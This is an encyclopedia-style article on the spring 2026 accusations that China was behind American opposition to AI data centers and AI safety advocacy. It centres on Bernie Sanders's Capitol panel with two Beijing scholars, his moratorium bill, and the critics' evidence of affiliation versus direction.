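# Accusations of Chinese influence after Bernie Sanders's April 2026 AI panel

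## The April 2026 panel and the terms of the dispute

In the spring of 2026, a number of American officials, politicians and commentators argued that China was stirring up, or at least stood to gain from, two movements in the United States. One opposes new data centers, which house the computers that artificial intelligence runs on. The other, AI safety advocacy, seeks rules or international agreements against severe harm from advanced AI. The argument drew wide attention because of a public discussion at the US Capitol on the evening of Wednesday, April 29, about whether AI threatens human survival. The host was Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Two of his four guests work in Beijing and sit on a Chinese government advisory committee. Five weeks earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill to stop the construction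 of AI data centers nationwide.

Sanders's office announced the event as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined Sanders in person. Two scholars in Beijing joined by video: Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Broadband Breakfast, in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), reported that the event lasted about 75 minutes and that it was 7 a.m. on Thursday for the two men in China. Because of the time difference, Xue's institute at Tsinghua dates the event to April 30 in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential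 AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Xue and Zeng joined the panel by video link, but some later accounts put them on stage with Sanders. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* made this small error, as did *Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), an essay by the commentator Alexander Muse. Muse's essay also described Sanders nodding along to talk of how America should slow down its own AI industry. Readers can check who said what in a full transcript.

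### What the speakers argued

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders opened by comparing the AI industry to a runaway train without brakes. He complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the danger and called for governments to cooperate, as Washington and Moscow once had to over nuclear weapons. He then asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, was exaggerating when he said AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

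Tegmark thought the figure was too low. He said the risk is probably well above 20 percent if companies continue without regulation, because they are openly trying to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every job, and nobody knows how to control it. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before releasing a product, just as a sandwich shop has to pass a health inspection before it sells anything.

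Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if governments do nothing. The companies are building agents, systems that act for long periods without supervision, and researchers have no reliable way to give such systems the goals people intend, or even to tell afterwards whether they failed. Krueger was the only panelist to say explicitly that "we really urgently need to slow down". The reply he hears most often is that China would keep going. He answered that the US government had never seriously proposed to China and other countries that they all stop together.

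Tegmark added that such an approach might work without trust. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that the other did not want to die in a nuclear war. Similarly, a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has its own reasons not to build one and to stop anyone else from building one. The argument depends on both governments believing they would lose control, and nothing said that evening established that China's leaders believe this. Xue and Zeng spoke as scholars and made no commitments on Beijing's behalf.

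Zeng agreed that the danger is real. He referred to a statement on superintelligence that he, Tegmark and Xue had all supported, and said there was still no scientific evidence of a way to keep such a system safe. Much of what he said was about human behavior. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, so he concluded that AI is a "mirror" of the data people produce. He disagreed with Krueger's darker forecast and hoped for a "super altruistic" AI that would live alongside people. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he told Sanders, but he objected to the current design. He also wanted AI kept out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and asked for measures concrete enough to carry out.

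Xue made more cautious claims about the risk itself. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, but in the transcript Sanders never asks Xue that question, and Xue spoke of "great uncertainty" about AI's risks. He said international efforts were fragmented because of this uncertainty, the slowness of rule-making compared with the technology, and the rivalry between the major AI countries. Asked what China does at home, he described a system that moves quickly, accepts gaps, works with companies and avoids heavy punishment unless there is clear danger to the public. He granted that the system had weaknesses but credited it with supporting China's AI advancement, so his account did not suggest that China was slowing AI development.

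In his most quoted remark, Xue called the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He sees a global contest to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, in which a disruptive innovation could produce new leaders. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), his institute's version of his answers, says that companies from other countries may lead in years to come. The claim of a global contest is weak as a description of 2026, since Xue himself said that many of the leading companies are American or Chinese. He did not deny the political rivalry, but proposed "safe zones" within it where the two countries could work together on safety standards, technology and protocols. He also asked both to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

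Neither Chinese scholar asked the United States to slow down. Neither mentioned data centers, Sanders's bill or any American law, or proposed anything that would bind only one country. The Washington Post's editorial board, which Pekingnology quotes, wrote that they had made the case for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. That also somewhat overstates what they said. Xue listed UN bodies among the existing efforts he considered inadequate, and Zeng recalled briefing the Security Council.

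Zeng's support for the superintelligence statement was the closest either scholar came to asking for a halt. The statement's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. It names no country. A critic can fairly argue that a worldwide ban would set American companies back the most because they lead. That argument is about who would benefit, and its strength doesn't depend on whether any Chinese scholar endorsed the ban.

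After the panel, Sanders urged the American and Chinese presidents to cooperate by letting top scientists share technical information and work out "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior. His office released the request on May 11 as the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (2026).

### What the moratorium bill would do

The proposal to slow American AI came from Sanders's own bill, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, presented on March 25. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), said the bill "would slow down the development of AI" so that lawmakers and the public had time to respond.

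A data center moratorium is a legal halt on building new data centers in a county, a state or the whole country. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) (S. 4214) would impose a national halt from the day it became law. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined, and any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts and equipment typical of AI computing, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. The bill would ban starting or continuing construction of such sites and upgrading existing ones. Centers already running could continue to operate as they are.

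The bill sets no end date. The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that together did the following:

- required the federal government to review and approve AI products before release;
- prevented job losses from AI and shared the industry's gains with the public;
- ensured that later data centers would not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- gave affected communities the power to reject a data center, and required union jobs with strong labor standards at those that went ahead.

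One of those laws would also have to expressly lift the moratorium. If Congress could not agree on all of this, the moratorium would remain in place indefinitely.

These conditions combine two causes that often have different supporters. AI safety advocates demand federal safety review, while the conditions on electricity bills and community consent come from local opposition to data centers, where many residents have no particular view on superintelligence. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with their own moratoriums by the time of the announcement.

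The bill's treatment of other countries is important to the later accusations. Its findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a slowdown, but both men had said that other countries would have to slow down too. The moratorium has no such condition and would stop American construction whatever China did. But the bill would also forbid the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could meet that test, and China, which is trying to buy or copy advanced American computing technology, would be among the countries hurt. The ban would also make it hard for American companies to move their building projects abroad.

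The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report that PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. It had no cosponsors as of April 21, a week before the panel, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, listed in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) later listed fourteen cosponsors and showed the House bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

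At least one prominent Republican has since backed the idea. After his party's losses in the November midterms, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri included a national data center moratorium in his plans for the final weeks of the Republican majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The Senate as a whole preferred a milder measure. It voted 73 to 25 that month to open debate on a broad energy bill with a provision that would make developers pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. Sanders had already gone further in September, when he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

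### Why data centers matter to AI

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. Every answer the model then produces takes more computing. Both kinds of work happen in data centers, so the supply of data centers limits how large the next models can be and how many people can use them. Data centers also use a lot of electricity. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, cited an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4 percent of the national total (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*).

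Muse makes the strategic case in an earlier essay, *China's Two-Front War on American AI* (Amuse on X). He argues that America's lead rests on talent, capital and computing power, and that computing power is the slowest to reproduce because it requires land, permits and electricity as well as chips. In his view, each month of delay therefore gives Chinese developers more time to catch up. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. Existing centers would keep working during a moratorium, so the effect would build up over time. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes testimony to Congress by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. Chan supports helping the data center buildout, but he expects the long-run winner to be the country that best turns AI into broad economic gains, which takes more than having the strongest models.

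### What would show foreign control

An influence operation is an organized effort by a state or its agents to change opinion or policy in another country. It is covert if it hides who is behind it. A video on China Global Television Network is open, since anyone can find out that the Chinese state owns the channel. By contrast, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes a report by the social network X that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had quietly tried to turn Americans against AI data centers.

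Accusations of Chinese influence often conflate four things that need different evidence. The easiest to establish is affiliation, meaning a post in a state body or a formal tie to one. Xue, for example, chairs an expert committee that Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* describes as backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. That is a reason to ask how freely he can speak, but it does not show that anyone told him what to say on April 29.

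Alignment of interests means that a policy would benefit a foreign state, regardless of who proposes it or why. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives or contacts. If he is right, the moratorium serves a Chinese interest just as much when Hawley proposes one.

Amplification means spreading or repeating a message that others started. In March 2026 the state newspaper China Daily ran an article on rising American electricity prices that quoted an economics professor at Siena University. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* presented this and similar coverage as a sign that Beijing wants to impede American AI. That may well be true, but the article cited an American professor on an American issue. Samm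 Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told Capelouto that Chinese state media was probably "riding that wave" and had not started it.

Direction means that a foreign state orders, requests or controls what someone does. Muse gives the good example of a document in which a Chinese official instructs a chapter of Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, to oppose an electrical substation in Pennsylvania. He concedes that no such document exists.

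An accusation of foreign control needs evidence of direction. The other three can give investigators a reason to look, but all of them can be present when the accused person acted entirely on their own judgment. Even proof of a covert operation is not enough, because a state that runs fake accounts does not necessarily control the residents whose complaints those accounts repeat. Foreign money strengthens the case, but a donor may be paying for work that a group already wanted to do, so it matters whether the money came with a request or a condition.

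Muse disagrees about how much proof is necessary. He writes that a sensible counterintelligence policy "does not require certainty of direction to act on convergence of interest". That is reasonable for watching for foreign interference or requiring groups to disclose their donors, since governments routinely guard against things they cannot yet prove. It does not justify saying that a particular senator, scholar or county activist is doing Beijing's work. Convergence of interest is also a very loose test. Muse applies it to Republican legislators who vote for moratoriums, and by the same logic it would apply to almost anyone who objects to a data center for any reason.

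### From the bill to the first accusations

The suspicion that China was behind opposition to data centers is slightly older than the bill. The panel gave it faces and a date.

- **March 4, 2026:** Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, suggests that China and Russia may be feeding the American press misinformation about data centers. He adds that he is not sure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S* (2026).
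- **March 25:** Sanders introduces S. 4214.
- **April 16:** An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), accuses groups with overseas donors of a coordinated attack on data centers.
- **April 27:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticizes Sanders over the coming panel, as Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026) recorded that evening. His complaint is that Sanders is inviting "foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".
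- **Just before the panel:** The Free Beacon links Sanders's guests to Chinese state media coverage of data centers, and Fox News reports on the scholars' government ties.
- **April 29:** Sanders answers that if President Trump can sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries can do the same, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported a few hours before the event.
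- **May 1:** A blog reposts part of *Beijing's Trojan Horse*, in which Muse calls the panel a distraction and turns on the nonprofits that lobby state legislatures for AI laws.

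## Objections to Xue Lan and Zeng Yi taking part

Most of the panel's best-known critics objected before it began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted his complaint two days ahead, conservative outlets published critical articles before the event, and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee attacked Sanders on the morning of the panel. They could not yet know what Xue and Zeng would say, so they were objecting to the guest list and to Sanders's politics.

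Critics mixed two objections, either of which could be right even if the other is wrong. One is that Xue and Zeng speak for the Chinese government, so a senator should not give them a platform in the Capitol. The other is that Sanders's policy is unwise, either because a data center moratorium would help China or because the United States should not cooperate with China on AI at all.

### What the critics said

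Bessent's post complained about "foreign nationals" and compared the event to "channeling Hugo Chavez", the late Venezuelan president, for advice on the American economy, Domino Theory reported. He also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. A rule against hearing foreigners on AI regulation would also exclude Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, so Bessent's real concern was presumably China.

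In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called China's involvement "concerning". Stoll went much further, describing the scholars as Sanders's "Chinese allies" and the event as part of a joint campaign, based only on a planned discussion and the guests' employers. She also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir, who said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back and that it was hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or merely naive.

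Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, made the most personal attack. The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) quotes him calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security" because Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War and "embraces Chinese communism". Crawford sees classified intelligence but cited none, and the quoted remarks do not mention Xue, Zeng or anything the Chinese government had done.

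Fox News carried more developed objections to the invitation. Michael Sobolik, a China expert at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He said Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that China doesn't reciprocate. It had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had moved to Singapore, and had barred the founders from leaving China during its review. Harrigan thought Sanders was inviting a country that shuts out American companies to join the discussion. Both men equated the two scholars with the Chinese Communist Party or the Chinese state.

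Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, later called the panel "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy*. That record is a good reason to guard American laboratories, but a weaker reason to object to a public livestream, where there was little to steal.

Other critics focused on the policy. In a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler shares some of Sanders's unease about AI, especially its effects on art and relationships. But he argues that the Chinese Communist Party can't be a reliable partner because it uses its best technology for repression and surveillance and wants to replace the United States as the leading power. He writes that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that only "credible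 American force" made it comply. This is a serious argument against any AI agreement that rests on promises, but it is weaker against one with inspections and penalties. It doesn't depend on whom Xue and Zeng work for. The Washington Post's editorial board also attacked the policy, under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

Some AI safety advocates also regard China as an adversary. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which promotes AI safety to conservative audiences. He accepted that the US would talk to China about AI but said it must do so "from a position of strength", as quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

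Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, combined the two objections in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington*. He called the guests "two top Chinese AI officials", described opposition to data centers as surrender, and suggested that one might wonder whose side Sanders was on. The combination creates suspicion because a reader who believes the moratorium would help China, and then learns that Sanders hosted two Chinese officials, may assume that his link to them explains why he sponsored it. But Sanders had proposed a moratorium in December, as Stoll noted, more than four months before the panel.

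### Sanders's reply

Sanders answered on the day of the panel that American and Chinese scientists could meet if Trump and Xi Jinping could. In remarks that Semafor quoted, he added that competition with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on keeping AI safe.

Two weeks later, Bessent was himself in talks with China about AI. At the Beijing summit, he said the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). After that, it was hard to argue that Americans should never discuss AI safety with Chinese representatives.

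Bessent had not exactly contradicted himself, though, because he said that America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk and that keeping it was "of utmost importance". On that view, American officials should negotiate while ahead, and a senator who tries to halt data centers is giving away the leverage that makes negotiation possible. Sanders's comparison with Trump doesn't address this. It also leaves out the fact that a president bargains on behalf of a government, while panel guests try to persuade the public. But the guests could not commit anyone to anything, and their audience was free to disagree with them.

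Sanders kept to his position. In the statement his office released before the summit, he asked for progress toward a treaty to ban superintelligence. In September he urged Trump to negotiate a comprehensive AI treaty with Xi, again citing Reagan and Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

The writer Robert Wright defended the panel on different grounds in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. He argues that accusations of disloyalty are useful to AI companies because fear of China discourages regulation at home and agreements abroad. Lonsdale and Andreessen's firm both fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that backs the advocacy group Build American AI. The group's director had tweeted that Sanders let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join by video. Wright concedes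 that the director is no Joseph McCarthy and has not tried to get anybody fired over ideology, but worries that people of Chinese ancestry in the American tech industry will become afraid to say what they think about AI.

Wright's point about money shows who gains from the accusation, but it can't show that the accusation is false, just as China's gain from a moratorium can't show that China is behind it.

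### The posts the two men hold

Grogan was wrong to call Xue and Zeng "czars", since neither runs a ministry or issues binding rules. But both advise the Chinese state more closely than the titles "professor" or "scientist" suggest.

Xue is a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The premier appoints counsellors to study policy questions and make recommendations, which the government can ignore. Singer, Elmgren and Guest call Xue "an important external adviser" to the council in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms, one of which is that AI should always remain under human control. At Tsinghua he runs an institute on AI governance and is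 dean of Schwarzman College, a master's program in which about 80 percent of students come from outside China.

Xue told the panel that the expert committee's principles gave "general guidance" and that laws on data and cybersecurity came afterwards. The binding rules come from government departments. Zeng said that evening, as an example, that ten ministries had jointly issued new measures on AI services that imitate human companions.

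Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and a member of the committee that Xue chairs. He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Singer and colleagues, that institute is roughly the city of Beijing's counterpart to a national AI safety institute, and it appears to test Chinese models for safety. Fox News, which calls him "Li" at that point in the article, quotes him as telling TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". That is a fair reason not to treat him as an outsider to government.

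Another tie received less attention, although it supports the critics' case better than most of what they cited. Xue and Zeng both helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists both among its leaders. Singer and colleagues found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI, which means that speaking for China is part of both men's work in some settings. They described the association's relationship with the government as ambiguous, but thought its leaders' claim of official support was credible.

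Sanders disclosed a connection to government. The transcript in Pekingnology shows that he introduced Xue as chair of the national expert committee and Zeng as a member of it. He also mentioned Xue's fellowship at the Brookings Institution and Zeng's place on a United Nations advisory board. He left out Xue's State Council post and the association, and the audience would have been better informed if he had included them.

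Stoll also says that Tsinghua works closely with the Chinese military, and she links it to a 2018 hacking campaign against organizations in Alaska involved in trade talks with China. An American laboratory should weigh such facts before sharing technology with the university, but they are little evidence about the head of its AI policy institute, whom Stoll doesn't connect to either the military work or the hacking.

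### Appearances in Chinese state media

The most detailed case against the two scholars appeared on May 18 in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, was previously a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent. Lyman calls Xue and Zeng "veteran PRC state-media voices" and says they spent years carrying out the English-language "playbook" of Chinese state media.

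For Zeng, Lyman cites a November 2022 opinion article in China Daily, a long interview on the state broadcaster CGTN in May 2025, repeated CGTN appearances in 2024 and 2025, and at least four items in the tabloid Global Times since 2023, three of them opinion pieces by Zeng. For Xue, he cites one CGTN interview and at least six appearances in China Daily and Global Times across 2024 and 2025.

The strongest item on the list is Zeng's article *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), in which he praised a position paper that the Chinese government had released a week earlier. Lyman notes that Zeng also used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans, about building a community with a shared future. Readers should know that Zeng was promoting official policy under his own name.

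The counts are harder to interpret. Six appearances in two years doesn't seem like much for a prominent professor. The state or the party controls China's main English-language outlets, so a Chinese expert who speaks to the domestic press in English will usually appear in one of them. Lyman does not compare the two with other Chinese academics or count their appearances in foreign media. Without such a comparison, the figures are not enough to distinguish a propagandist from an expert whom journalists often call.

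The examples deal with AI ethics, international governance and American controls on chip exports. None concerns American data centers, but Lyman writes that the two men had been working on "exactly the same set of US policy debates the moratorium addresses".

Lyman's argument relies heavily on the CGTN interview with Xue, but he gets its timing wrong. He correctly says it aired on February 20, 2025, then places it "less than three months" before the panel and later says Xue delivered the same position in the Senate "two months later". The actual gap was a little over 14 months. Both mistakes would follow from putting the interview and the panel in the same year. A two-month gap makes the interview look like preparation for the panel, but it took place 13 months before Sanders introduced his bill.

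Lyman also misstates what Xue said. In the interview, Xue discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model with relatively little computing power, and said that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate. The word "counterproductive" comes from CGTN's written summary, *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025). Lyman first attributes the wording to CGTN, but later writes that Xue himself called the controls counterproductive and repeated this position at the panel. According to the transcript, Xue did not mention chips or export controls that evening.

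Xue's views on export controls also do little to connect him to the moratorium. If he does consider the existing controls counterproductive, he has good reason to dislike the export ban in Sanders's bill, which would almost certainly cover China.

### Their record on AI safety

Both men were warning about advanced AI well before Sanders proposed a moratorium. In May 2023 Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark, Krueger and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Zeng later briefed the UN Security Council on the danger and advised on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads.

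Xue signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He, Bengio and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in a 2024 article in the journal Science. Within China, he led the drafting of a paper that described AI safety as a global public good.

This record makes it unlikely that either man took up AI safety to help a campaign against American data centers, but it doesn't show that they are independent of the state. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, report that Chinese academics are often the main channel through which new policy ideas reach the leadership, and that many of them advise senior party figures. Xue, Zeng and a few others used that position to push for a national AI safety body. The researchers call them "policy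 entrepreneurs" and say the experts behind the association appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

Many of the ideas behind the association came to China from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at a summit in England in November 2023, and some Chinese experts then wanted China to have one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically to comments about such institutes by Tegmark, who later sat beside Sanders at the Capitol. A suspicious official in Beijing could have used facts like these to allege foreign influence.

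The same study contains a better criticism of the two men than that they are puppets. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. By mid-2025 that support had not led to substantial safety rules at home, such as rigorous testing of the most advanced Chinese models, and the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth through AI. Beijing may therefore find it useful to have sincere people talk about safety abroad while it requires little of its own companies. That would be a reason to press Xue on what Chinese developers have to do. Sanders asked him how China regulates AI but didn't follow up on his general answer.

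### From affiliation to direction

The best argument for distrusting what Xue and Zeng said holds even if Beijing gave them no orders. In a one-party state, the government decides who receives advisory posts. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. The Manus case that Harrigan raised suggests that Beijing will keep people from leaving the country when it cares enough about the technology involved. An expert living under such a government knows roughly which remarks would end a career. Whatever a State Council counsellor says in the US Capitol is therefore probably something Beijing at least tolerates.

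Parts of the transcript fit this argument. Xue and Zeng described Chinese regulation favorably, and Xue admitted its weaknesses only in general terms. Neither mentioned China's use of AI for surveillance. When Sanders asked about lessons from history, Zeng first returned to an earlier question to describe China's new protections for children. He also said that scientists need "a very independent role" to tell the world the truth, which is harder to do in China than in the United States. Listeners had good reason to discount what they heard about how well China governs AI.

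Limits on what Xue and Zeng can say help to predict what they would leave out, but they don't show that Beijing told them what to say. Much of what they said doesn't depend on trusting either man. For example, Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep a superintelligence safe. Tegmark and Krueger said much the same, and anyone can check the claim by looking for such evidence.

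If Beijing had sent Xue and Zeng to slow down American AI, they made little use of the opportunity. Many people in the room worked for members of Congress, yet neither scholar mentioned Sanders's bill. Zeng did support a worldwide halt to superintelligence, but that would also bind Chinese laboratories, and it fits poorly with Chinese leaders' reliance on AI for growth. Someone who believes in a hidden campaign can reply that an open appeal would have been clumsy. That may be true, but then the transcript isn't evidence for the theory, because almost anything the two men said would fit it.

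Extending the accusation from the scholars to Sanders requires further evidence. Lyman calls the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign". Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the boldest version of the claim in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). He wrote that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating, through none other than Sen. Bernie Sanders", a campaign against American data centers. His evidence was the bill, Sanders's published warnings about AI, and the panel. The bill and many of the warnings came before the panel, so the guests' appearance there can't explain them. Neither Rosen nor Lyman cites evidence of Chinese direction, such as a ministry's instructions to Xue or a request from Chinese officials to Sanders's staff.

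Rosen returned to the subject in July in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026), after OpenAI had reported that covert accounts from China were posting about data centers. He had more evidence of Chinese activity than in May but claimed less about Sanders, writing that China was benefiting from the "unwitting assistance" of progressive lawmakers. That describes an alignment of interests and would be just as true if Sanders had never invited anyone from Beijing.

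## The newsletter "Beijing's Trojan Horse"

Alexander Muse thought most critics of the panel were focusing on the wrong thing. He is a fellow at the John Milton Freedom Foundation and writes political commentary for conservatives under the name "amuse" in the newsletter *amuse on X*. He published an essay on the panel within two days of it. On May 1, a blog reposted the opening, about 300 words, with a link to the rest. The blog's heading was *Beijing's Trojan Horse*, a phrase that isn't in the reposted passage, so the blogger may have invented it. The blogger probably also added the word "communist", which appears in brackets before Sanders's name.

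### The case for overriding state AI laws

In the reposted passage Muse gives his argument but not the evidence for it. The argument goes like this:

1. The most effective influence operation of 2026 is one that does not look like an influence operation.
2. The panel looked exactly like one, so it was "a useful spectacle" and a distraction.
3. The real damage comes from a coalition of nonprofits that lobbies in 38 state legislatures.
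4. The money and ideas of those nonprofits trace back to "the same upstream ecosystem that platformed Xue and Zeng".
5. Congress must therefore override state AI laws. Muse calls this federal preemption "a national security necessity" and no longer just a preference for less regulation.

The opening premise makes the argument hard to test. Because covert operations hide, a lack of visible signs doesn't rule one out, but it isn't evidence of one either. Muse would need other evidence, such as a payment or a message, to tell a well-hidden Chinese operation from an ordinary American lobby. He also writes that the coalition has been operating "in plain sight for over a decade", which fits badly with the Trojan horse label, since in the legend the Greeks built the horse and hid soldiers inside it. The label better suits the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*, which is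 about a model that a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, built.

Muse also describes both of Sanders's guests as advisors to China's State Council, but only Xue is one. Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which shares many of Muse's suspicions, identifies Zeng by his Beijing institute instead.

### Where the money and ideas come from

The phrase "upstream ecosystem" suggests Beijing, but Sanders, an American senator, gave Xue and Zeng their platform, and Tegmark, who sat beside him, founded an American nonprofit. Muse's literal claim is that the groups lobbying in the states share funders and ideas with the Western AI safety movement. Some of them may well do so, but that would not make them Chinese.

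On June 8, writing as amuse, Muse named the funders he had in mind in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*. The main one is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife donate. It supports journalists who cover AI, fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies, and a Georgetown University think tank. Muse considers this his best-documented evidence, and all the money he traces to a named person in it is American.

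Muse argues that these donors hold "selection power", meaning they can shape a debate by choosing whom to fund, without telling anyone what to say. This is a reasonable worry about any large funder, including the investors who finance the AI industry's own political groups. Muse tried to demonstrate it by applying for a grant from the Tarbell Center, which funds AI journalism, and announced that a rejection would show the center was buying a viewpoint. One rejection couldn't show that, because grant programs turn people down for many reasons. Comparing the accepted proposals with the rejected ones would be more informative.

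Muse does allege foreign money in the campaign against data centers, but he concedes that his case there rests "more on motive plus mechanism than on signed confessions".

The timeline is a problem for his claim that the nonprofits' "intellectual lineage runs through Beijing-aligned framings". A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. A coalition that has been at work for more than a decade would have started before that, so it can't have begun with Chinese ideas, though it could have picked them up later.

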